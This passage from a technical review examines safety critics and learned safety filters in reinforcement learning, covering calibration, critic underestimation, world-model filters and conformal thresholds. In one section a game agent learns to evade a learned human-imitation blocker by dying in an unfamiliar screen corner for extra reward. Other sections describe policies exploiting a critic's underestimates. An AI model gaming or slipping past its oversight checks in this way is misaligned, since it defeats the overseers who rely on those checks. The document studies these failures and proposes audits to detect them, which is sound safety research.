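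If a critic inflates all its scores in the same way, a developer can correct them afterwards using observed outcomes. Zhong and colleagues use temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses a predictor's scores without changing their order. A correction that preserves the order can't fix the scores in the table above, where A and B are equally dangerous, because it would still rate A above B.

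### Whose failure the critic predicts

Even an accurate failure probability is specific to one policy. In SQRL's theory, that is the policy with the filter switched on. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that data from early, reckless policies would make the critic too pessimistic, because a careful action looks dangerous if reckless ones follow it.

Their program instead draws the next action from the policy without the filter when it computes the training target, because early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. The critic therefore estimates the risk of taking one action and then continuing without the filter. This would tend to overstate the risk for an agent that keeps using the filter, as xSRL's critic does once developers add a shield, while the discount of 0.7 understates it. The two errors might roughly cancel in some states, but we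 can't tell which ones from a failure rate for the whole system.

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared two critics in the same scene, where a simulated robot had to reach a target among obstacles. One critic learned from a policy that moved at random, and the other from a recovery policy trained to avoid collisions. They drew a heatmap of each critic's estimates across the scene, with the robot's action set to zero. The estimated risk fell evenly in all directions with distance from an obstacle under the random policy, but not under the recovery policy.

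Wang and colleagues conclude that the random policy gives a better safety critic than the recovery policy does. Agents earned more reward with fewer violations when the random policy's critic triggered the recovery policy than when the recovery policy's own critic did. The random policy's critic also worked better as a trigger than a rule based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. They attribute this to the critic taking the robot's action into account.

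But an even heatmap isn't necessarily more accurate, because the probability of failure depends on how the robot moves. A robot that moves at random is in more danger the closer it gets to an obstacle, while one that steers away may be quite safe right beside it unless something blocks its way out. If a random mover would hit the obstacle 40% of the time from some position and the recovery policy 1% of the time, estimates of 0.4 and 0.01 are both correct. The uneven heatmap could still be wrong, since a policy that avoids obstacles collects little data near them. Someone could check by starting the recovery policy from many points in the scene and counting the collisions.

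The random policy's critic can't describe the trained robot, because the trained robot won't move at random. Wang and colleagues also ran their trained task policies without the recovery policy. The average cost was 15.8 for a policy trained without supervision, 8.0 for one trained under supervision, and 5.8 and 4.3 for two that also received extra reward for imitating the recovery policy. The critic would give all four policies the same estimate for the same state and action, although the first policy's average cost was almost four times that of the last.

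An auditor who wants to know what this agent will do needs a critic for this agent's policy that accounts for any filter that will be active. Critics for other policies are useful for other purposes. The random policy's critic gives early warning near any obstacle, and a critic for the best possible policy would show whether failure can still be avoided.

### What a calibration report should contain

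To check a failure-probability critic, a reader would need at least the following:

1. The event, the period and the policy. "Falls within 200 steps, with the filter on" is something an observer can count. For a discounted critic, the report should either convert the estimates or weight each observed failure by γ^k.
2. A table of predicted and observed failure rates, from runs that the critic didn't learn from, with the number of cases in each row.
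3. Summary figures for calibration, bias and ranking. Zhong and colleagues use the expected calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1.
4. Separate results for dangerous states, and for the policy before and after it trains against the critic.

The separate results matter because failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, a predictor that always outputs 0.01 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099. A predictor that always outputs 0 has a Brier score of 0.01. The two scores are nearly the same, and neither predictor distinguishes dangerous states from safe ones.

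A filter that blocks actions with high estimates also prevents the outcomes that would show whether those estimates were right. If a robot never takes actions rated above 0.1, its record contains no evidence of how often they fail. In a simulator, developers can restore the state just before a refused action, carry out the action many times and count the failures.

None of the methods that train a critic on the discounted failure equation comes with a report on the critic's calibration. Srinivasan and colleagues and Bharadhwaj and colleagues measured how often their agents failed, and Wang and colleagues also provided heatmaps. Pan and colleagues made the most direct comparison with true probabilities, but they predicted success rather than failure and worked in a small grid world. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* used a far more complex robot and compared its critic's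 predictions with the discounted cost that followed. The rank correlation was 0.773, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. That is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the predicted values themselves were accurate.

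## Cost critics that the policy is trained to lower

A policy trained to lower a critic's cost estimate comes to favor both safe actions and actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The update does not distinguish between the two, so the policy ends up exploiting the critic's errors without intending to.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions that each have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The critic is unbiased because its estimates average 5. But if the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages about 3.5, while the action's true cost is still 5.

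The same thing happens when the true costs differ. Let Q(a) be the true cost of action a, ε(a) the critic's error, which averages zero, and a* the action that is really cheapest. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for a*:

min_a [Q(a) + ε(a)] ≤ Q(a*) + ε(a*).

The right-hand side averages Q(a*), the true minimum, so the lowest estimate is on average at or below Q(a*). The gap grows with the number of actions. In the example, the lowest estimate averages 4.4 with two actions and 2.5 with a hundred. If the critic makes the same error on every action, the gap disappears, because the errors no longer affect which action comes out lowest.

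This critic is biased only on the actions the agent prefers, so an auditor who tested it on randomly chosen actions would find no bias.

Most agents are also trained to maximize reward, which weakens the effect. Suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, the reward estimates are as noisy as the cost estimates, and the agent maximizes estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. The cost estimate for the chosen action is then unbiased at λ = 0, but too low on average by 1.1 at λ = 1 and by 1.5 at λ = 4. So when λ rises because the policy has exceeded its cost limit, the policy also becomes more likely to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

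Errors then spread to earlier states. Q-learning, which has no separate actor, trains each estimate toward c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′), so its target already contains the minimum. If every state offered ten equally costly actions and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, each step would add an underestimate of about 0.15. At γ = 0.9, these underestimates would add up to about 1.4.

An actor-critic agent takes no explicit minimum, but Gao and colleagues argue that it has the same problem. They adapt an argument from TD3, an algorithm designed to counter overestimated rewards. Start from one policy and take a small step in two ways, once following the true costs, which gives π, and once following the critic, which gives π̂. Each step does at least as well as the other by the measure that guided it. Writing Q for the true cost and Q̂ for the estimate, averaged over states:

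Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π)  and  Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

If the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of π, then Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π), and the inequalities combine to give Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q(π̂). The critic therefore underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy it helped to produce. The condition is needed because a critic that starts well above the true cost can stay above it, which many of the remedies rely on.

### Measured underestimation and a memory of unsafe states

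Gao and colleagues looked for the bias in two established algorithms, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, by comparing each critic's estimates with the true cost averaged over 1,000 episodes. Both critics' estimates were consistently and substantially too low during training, in several environments. The argument predicts this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since a critic that lags behind a worsening policy would also underestimate the cost.

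Their remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has recently come to harm. It works as follows:

1. The agent stores the states in which its previous policy incurred a cost. A fixed random projection f compresses each state while roughly preserving distances.
2. For each new state s, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an intrinsic cost, c_I = √(Σ K(f(s), f(s_i))). The similarity K is ξ/(l² + ξ), where l is the distance between the two compressed states and ξ is 0.001.
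3. It adds βc_I to the critic's usual training target, where β is an adjustable weight.
4. It compares the critic with the costs of sampled runs. If the critic is too low, β rises, and if it is too high, β falls.

The intrinsic cost falls quickly as a state's distance from its stored neighbors increases. Before normalization, the cost is √10, or about 3.2, for a state that coincides with all ten neighbors. It is about 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from all of them and about 0.1 at a distance of 1.

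Gao and colleagues ran MICE with six random seeds per task and published the results as learning curves, without totals, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

| Tasks | Compared with | Constraint violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four navigation tasks with hazards or boundaries | PID Lagrangian, CUP, Saute, Simmer | Fewer | Similar or higher |
| Four running tasks with a speed limit | The same four | None throughout training | Higher than Saute and Simmer, which also aim for zero violations |
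| Two button-pressing tasks | CPO | Fewer | Comparable |

"None" means that the average cost per episode stayed below the limit of 25, so the robots may still have broken the speed limit at times.

MICE's estimates were also much closer to the measured costs. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agents earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. When a critic underestimates the cost of particular actions, raising all its estimates is apparently no substitute for correcting the estimates for those actions.

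Taken literally, the formula for β makes the correction fade toward zero however wrong the critic still is. The formula includes a factor of γⁿ, where n counts the updates, because the convergence proof needs it. At γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, and from then on MICE is effectively an ordinary cost critic. Until then, its output mixes predicted cost with closeness to remembered unsafe states, so an auditor would need to know β to interpret it.

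### Forgetting what danger looks like

A policy that learns to avoid dangerous states also stops producing examples of them. The critic trains mostly on recent runs, so it then gets hardly any data on those states, and its cost estimates for them can drift uncorrected. Upward drift goes unnoticed because the policy keeps avoiding those states, whereas downward drift leads the policy back to them.

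*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill and moves left or right. The reward grows with height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. A deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, quickly learned to stay near the top without falling. With more training, it ended up always moving right. In the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole, the same algorithm eventually failed at a constant rate. A large penalty for falling doesn't fix this, because the penalty has no effect once the falls have dropped out of the stored data.

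Lipton and colleagues added a separate network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. Each update draws half of its examples from each store, so the fear model keeps training on dangerous states even when they become rare. The agent then subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a fixed factor, from its training target.

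In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the result depended on how early the fear model gave a warning. On the bad runs, its output was nonzero only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. On the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which marked a state as mildly dangerous while the agent could still recover. Safety results on three Atari games were mixed. The agent with a fear model lost fewer lives in Asteroids and learned to score in Freeway, where the ordinary agent never did. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often.

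The fear model's output is described as a probability, but the even split between the two stores distorts it. The split counters forgetting by showing the network a much higher proportion of dangerous states than the agent meets. If 1% of all states come shortly before a catastrophe, a state with a 1% risk would get a score of about 0.5. The output therefore needs correcting before it is used as a forecast.

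MICE cites this work and uses its memory partly for the same purpose, but it stores only the unsafe states visited by the previous policy. If that policy was safe, there is little to store, and forgetting could presumably start again.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether agents keep repeating mistakes because they forget. Their agent played Pong, and they defined a catastrophe as its paddle going close to the bottom of the screen. A separate program blocked every such move and penalized the agent, so they could count attempted catastrophes without any occurring. Once the agent had mastered the game, they switched off its learning, its random choice of actions, or both. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

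| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate fell only when learning stopped. Randomness in the agent's choices can't be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued raised the rate. In the trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The forgetting here occurred in the policy, but a cost critic that learns from the same runs loses the same examples.

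Human supervision is also limited by the shortage of examples. In Pong, the blocking program needed about 120 labeled catastrophes. The untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so a person who took 0.8 seconds per observation could collect them in about four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the area, it attempted one about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

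### An agent that found a gap in its blocker

The blocking program, called the Blocker, is a network trained to imitate a person. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play at reduced speed and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The Blocker then took over. It scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. It predicts a person's decision rather than a sum of future costs, so it isn't a cost critic, but the agent trains against it in much the same way. The agent gets a penalty for blocked actions and the game's reward for the rest.

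Saunders and colleagues tried it in three games.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame with the retrained Blocker, against 0.005 with no oversight |

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it hadn't trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. That is a good result, but the concept it had to learn was very simple, and agents have no particular reason to enter that area in ordinary Pong.

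In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it would then repeat part of level 1, where an unskilled player scores more than on level 2. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker did not prevent these deaths.

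Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that make a network fail. The agent explored at random and repeated whatever earned reward. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so label errors had caused part of the problem.

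Unlike the Blocker, a cost critic that keeps learning can correct its underestimates. When the policy moves to an action whose cost the critic underestimates, the agent incurs the real cost and the critic's estimate goes up. Online training therefore corrects many of the errors that the policy exploits, but only after the harm has happened. Because the Blocker stayed fixed, it couldn't forget old dangers or learn new ones.

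### Taking the highest of several estimates

If one critic's estimate is too low for an action, another's may not be. Many designers therefore train several critics and use the highest estimate. In the example with ten actions, the lowest estimate averages 3.5 with one critic, 4.3 with the higher of two and almost exactly 5 with the highest of four. But the highest of four averages 6 for an action picked at random, so the ensemble corrects the estimate for the chosen action by overstating the cost of the others.

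The calculation also assumes that the critics make independent errors, although they learn from the same data. Gao and colleagues tried using the higher of two critics' estimates with the PID Lagrangian method on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, which they attributed to correlation between the networks.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses four critics. Its agent adapts to a new task from its history of observations, rewards and costs, without changing its parameters. At each step, the agent takes the highest of the four cost estimates for each candidate action and compares that estimate with the remaining cost budget. If the estimate exceeds the budget by x, the agent multiplies the action's weight by exp(−x), so an action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 keeps about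 14% of its weight. Before the comparison, the program multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, which offsets some of the caution added by taking the highest estimate.

Kwon and colleagues also checked the critics for consistency. An estimate passes if it is at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the discounted lowest estimate among the candidates after that. The shortfall is how far an estimate falls below this sum, averaged over all steps. Its units aren't comparable between tasks.

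| Task | Passed, mean of four critics | Passed, highest of four | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid room with hidden hazards | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant (four-legged runner) | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

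Taking the highest estimate in the ensemble helped in three tasks and made things slightly worse in two. It can hurt because it raises the estimate for the next step as well as the current one. Even with the ensemble, 10% to 30% of steps failed the test. The test compares the critics' estimates with their own later ones, so it can't replace a comparison with the costs agents actually incur.

The effect on behavior varied just as much. Compared with the same kind of agent without the filter, the ant's average cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 while its return rose from 248 to 324. HalfCheetah's cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but its return also fell, by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the filter was too cautious in HalfCheetah because the network that predicts the next latent state was least accurate there.

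They also varied the number of candidate actions from 4 to 32. For the two runners, a stricter version of the filter, which when possible rejects any action predicted to exceed the cost limit, produced higher returns and higher costs as the number grew. The paper attributes this to small samples limiting the search for good actions. A larger sample is also more likely to include an action whose cost all four critics underestimate, which would help explain why costs rose.

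### When caution flattens the estimate

A policy learns from differences between estimates. If every action near a hazard has an estimate of about 0.9, the estimates reflect the danger but don't show the policy which actions are safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative safety critics, which deliberately inflate their estimates, often have this problem. Inflation can raise all the estimates or shrink the differences between them, and the policy then gets weak training signals and stops improving.

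Their alternative, the uncertain safety critic, inflates cost estimates mainly where it is unsure. It measures uncertainty by how much an example would change the critic's weights, given the other examples in the batch. An unfamiliar example would change them more, so the critic inflates its estimate more, and doubles the inflation if the example's predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, the method also moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples toward those of similar examples about which the critic is more confident.

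Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true cost map in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. Lower numbers are better.

| Error in | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the estimate | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness of hazard boundaries | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

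The conservative critic was the best at contrast and by far the worst at slope. Its map would show a person clearly which areas were dangerous but would guide the policy poorly in leaving them. An auditor who checks only whether a critic separates safe states from dangerous ones would miss this fault.

The maps come from one task, and the driving results are less clear. In that task, the uncertain critic had the lowest average cost, at 5.05 against a limit of 5, compared with 5.28 for the conservative critic and 5.65 for the standard one. However, the spreads were between 1.3 and 2.0. In a harder button-pressing task, the standard critic had the lowest cost, at 4.04 against 6.32 for the uncertain critic, but its agent earned only a third as much reward. The paper's headline reduction in violations, about 40%, matches a comparison with an agent that has no safety critic.

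### Rare disasters behind an average

A critic can predict the average cost perfectly and still not reveal the rare, high costs that matter most to an auditor. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the episodes when a guard is there. The limit is 5. If the guard appears 10% of the time, the short route costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 on average, which is less than the long route. At 15%, the average is 4.7, still within the limit.

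A quantile critic predicts the distribution of costs instead of its mean. If it represents that distribution as ten equally likely outcomes, and the short route has a 10% chance of a guard, it would output nine 2s and a 20 for the short route and ten 4s for the long one. A designer can then limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The CVaR for the worst 5% is 20 on the short route and 4 on the long one.

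McCarthy and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind. All the agents that limited average cost took the short route. Agents trained with WCSAC, an existing method that limits CVaR, found the long route in only 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% when it appeared 10% of the time. The others got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think the stuck agents overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it enough to learn its true cost.

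The paper's own method, ORAC, trains several quantile critics. While exploring, it uses a low estimate of cost wherever the critics disagree, so the agent collects the missing data. This is the opposite of what a pessimistic ensemble does, and it makes training riskier. ORAC aims for a safe final policy and doesn't guarantee safe exploration. It found the long route in 100% and 80% of runs.

The mean and the tail also differed in a navigation task with a cost limit of 10. One ORAC policy, trained to keep the worst half of its episodes within the limit, had an average cost of 4.9 overall, 8.9 in the worst half, and 12.4 in the worst quarter. An auditor who saw only the overall average would think the policy stayed well within the limit.

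These are measured costs, and McCarthy and colleagues don't report how close the critics' predicted quantiles came to them. A critic also has the fewest examples in the tail, so its errors there are likely to be large. Training a policy to lower a tail estimate will select for those errors, just as training it to lower a mean estimate does.

### Signs that an auditor could see

The clearest sign of exploitation is a gap between predicted and realized cost that widens during training. To look for it, an auditor would save the policy and critic at several points, run each saved policy many times without further training, and compare the average discounted cost with what the critic had predicted from the same starting states. The numbers might look like this, with a limit of 5:

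| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Realized cost | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Signed bias | 0 | −2 | −5 |

The policy is hardly safer than it was midway through training, or even at the start. The critic's estimate of its cost now meets the limit, mostly because the estimate has fallen much more than the actual cost.

A critic can also be wrong because it lags behind a changing policy. But if the policy is getting safer, a lagging critic will overestimate cost, so lag can't explain the pattern in the table. When the cause is less clear, the auditor can freeze the policy and let the critic keep learning from new runs. The gap between estimated and actual cost should then shrink, whether lag or exploitation caused it. If the gap returns in the same direction whenever the policy resumes training, exploitation is the more likely cause.

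Several other checks could help to locate the problem:

- Compare the critic's errors for the actions the policy chooses with its errors for random actions in the same states. In the example with ten actions, the average error is −1.5 for the chosen action and zero over all ten.
- Train another critic on separate runs of the same policy and never use it to update the policy. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, it will rate the chosen action at about 5 when the first critic rates it at 3.5.
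- Watch the multiplier λ. In algorithms that adjust it from measured costs, it will keep rising even though the critic's estimate is already below the limit.
- Count the recent dangerous examples in the critic's training data. If there are almost none, its estimates for dangerous states rest on old learning that may have drifted.

Reward helps distinguish exploitation from ordinary failure. Before the Road Runner agent found its trick, its death rate spiked several times, but its reward fell each time, so it had no reason to repeat those failures. When it began waiting in the corner for the Coyote, its deaths rose because dying now earned it more points. Saunders and colleagues discovered the trick by watching videos of the agent, which kept going to a part of the screen it had rarely visited before.

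All of these checks need a record of harm that doesn't depend on the critic, such as the game's count of deaths in Road Runner. A cost signal from a trained network, as in language model training, isn't such a record, because the policy can exploit that network too.

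## Safety values computed inside a learned world model

The critics described so far learned from harm that happened to an agent in the real world or in a simulator. For a robot that handles open bags or stacked blocks, real failures are expensive and good simulators are rare. Some designers therefore train a network to predict the outcomes of the robot's actions, then calculate danger from those predictions. Unlike a cost critic's estimate, this value describes whether the robot could still avoid a failure, regardless of what its policy would do.

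### The best that the robot can still do

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to a robot arm that lifts an open bag of candy without spilling it. The robot's world model has an encoder, which compresses camera images into a latent, and a transition model, which predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. In what researchers call an imagined run, the transition model uses each predicted latent as input for the next prediction, so it can predict the results of a long series of actions while the robot stands still.

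A third network, the failure classifier, maps each latent to a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. It learns from images labeled as safe or failed, because labeling images is much easier than writing a formula that defines a spill.

The classifier recognizes a failure only once it is visible. After the robot has yanked the bag up too fast, the candy will spill whatever the robot does next, but none of it is on the table yet. To identify such states in advance, the method uses an equation from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory:

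V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}.

Here z′ is the latent that the transition model predicts after action a. The maximum selects the best action at each step, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way, so V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it responds as well as possible from z onward. If V(z) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failing.

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall. The margin is its distance from the wall in meters, and a crash counts as −0.2.

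| State | Margin now | What can happen next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 3 | Brake and stop short, or drive on and get too close | 1 |
| Stopped short | 1 | Stay there | 1 |
| Too close to stop | 0.5 | Crash | −0.2 |
| Crashed | −0.2 | Stay there | −0.2 |

The car that is too close to stop already has a negative value V, although it hasn't hit anything. The approaching car has a value of 1 because it can still brake, even if its driver never does. A high V therefore doesn't show that the agent will stay safe.

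In practice, networks learn a discounted version, because training on the original equation may not converge:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}.

*λ-Reachability* points out that the original value returns as γ approaches 1. With a lower γ, the current margin can make the value positive even when a crash is unavoidable. At γ = 0.9, the car that is too close to stop has a value of −0.13. A state one step earlier, with a margin of 2 and no way to avoid the crash, has a value of +0.08 and so looks safe.

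### Overriding the policy

A latent safety filter uses this value while the robot works. At each step, it encodes the camera image, predicts the latent that the task policy's proposed action would lead to, and checks that latent's value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep V as high as possible chooses the action. In the example, the filter would brake as soon as driving on would bring the car too close to stop in time.

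Nakamura and colleagues built a monitor that told safe states from unsafe ones with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. The filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. They caution that even an exact solution would offer assurance only within the robot's "representation of the world".

The sign of the value is easier to interpret than its size. Training the classifier mainly puts each score on the correct side of zero, so the margin can jump at the edge of failure and stay nearly flat elsewhere. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that the value then follows the same pattern and gives little warning until the last moment. In a simulated driving task, the margin's largest single-step change averaged 1.2 per run. Penalizing steep slopes during training reduced this to 0.17 without making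 the classifier less accurate. The paper also points out that a critic trained only on the fallback policy's actions will be unreliable for the task policy's actions, which are the ones a filter has to judge.

The safety value also depends on what counts as a failure. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and the margin reflects how much the current latent differs from the image's latent. The same scene can therefore count as safe or unsafe depending on the image. The method sets a conformal threshold for the similarity score and applies that threshold to the value without calibrating the value separately.

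### Imagined escapes

If the world model is wrong, the safety value computed from it can rate a dangerous situation as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place.

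In the wall example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that a car too close to stop will end up safely parked with a margin of 2. The value of that state becomes 0.5 instead of −0.2, so the filter lets the car drive on. The maximum in the equation tends to select such errors, just as a policy that minimizes a cost critic's output tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

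Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, adds a score for how unfamiliar a predicted step is. Five or ten small networks learn from the same data to predict the next latent, each giving a mean and a spread. The score is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If they predict different outcomes, the averaged prediction is wider than the individual ones and u is positive. For two networks that predict a single quantity, with means 4 apart, u is about 0.67 if each has a standard deviation of 1 but only 0.12 if each has a standard deviation of 4.

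The score has to take the action into account because the latent after an imagined escape looks ordinary. In a driving test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 94%. A version that checked only whether the latent was unusual reached about 78%.

A conformal threshold, ε, determines which scores count as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it using ordinary held-out runs, so it limits only false alarms.

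Finally, UNISafe replaces the margin with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. Any step with a score above ε now has a negative margin, even if the classifier sees nothing wrong. The fallback policy learns from the same margin, so it also avoids unfamiliar steps.

Seo and colleagues tested when this helps by training filters for a simulated car on 1,000 expert runs, all of them safe, and a varying number of random runs, some of them unsafe. The table shows the filters' balanced accuracy.

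| Random runs | Ordinary filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

With no examples of trouble, the ordinary filter was no better than guessing. With enough examples, the correction made no difference, which supports the explanation that missing data had caused the filter to overrate safety. In the version with 50 random runs, the ordinary filter rated 30% of unsafe states as safe, against 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe 63% of the time with the ordinary filter and 82% with UNISafe. Over all starting positions, it stayed safe 98% of the time with the ordinary filter and 97% with UNISafe, so UNISafe helped only in difficult cases.

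In a block-plucking task, a simulated arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe prevented more failures than the ordinary filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the ordinary filter. Since every sequence had originally toppled the tower, this test can't measure how often the filters would interrupt harmless moves.

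### When the predictors agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the networks reveals ignorance only if they are wrong in different ways. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied imagined runs of 50 steps in four simulated movement tasks. When a run started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its usual level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined runs had drifted back toward states common in training. The predicted rewards were also too high, but the experiments didn't measure safety.

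UNISafe has some protection against this drift because its value keeps the worst margin of the whole run. One step with high disagreement is enough to make the value negative, even if disagreement is low at the later steps. But the networks' predictions may agree at every step and still be wrong.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast. The world model had learned from 1,500 runs without the patch. Disagreement among the networks was no higher inside the patch than outside it, and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. This makes sense because the networks had all learned how the car moved at its normal speed, so comparing them couldn't reveal that the speed had changed.

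A rival method, ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), also failed. It raises the filter's threshold when an action's value is higher than the value calculated after the next observation. ACoFi was designed partly because treating every unfamiliar region as a failure can be too cautious. On the slippery patch, its error score stayed at zero for several steps. Both values came from a critic trained in the same faulty world model, so they could be consistent and still wrong.

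### Checking predictions against observations

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent predicted for each step and the latent the encoder produces once the camera image arrives. This error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery patch. Their filter uses recent errors to draw a ball around the next predicted latent and searches the ball for the lowest safety value. If the predicted latent has a value of 0.5 but the lowest value in the ball is −0.1, the filter uses −0.1 and intervenes. Unlike pessimistic ensembles of cost critics, which take the worst of several estimates for one state, this method takes the worst of one critic's estimates over many states.

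The radius of the ball comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose pattern changes over time. An ordinary conformal threshold stays fixed. Theirs moves after every observation:

α_next = α_now + λ(α − miss),

where α is the target miss rate, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A smaller α_now gives a larger radius. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers α_now by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring it to zero and make the radius infinite. A separate cap, set from held-out runs, then limits the search. The filter also begins each run at the cap, when it has few errors to learn from.

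Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target no matter how the data change. With these settings and without the cap, the average is within 17/T of the target after T steps. At the hardware robot's 15 steps per second, the average miss rate could still be as high as 37% after almost seven seconds. The guarantee also doesn't prevent misses from clustering at the worst possible moment.

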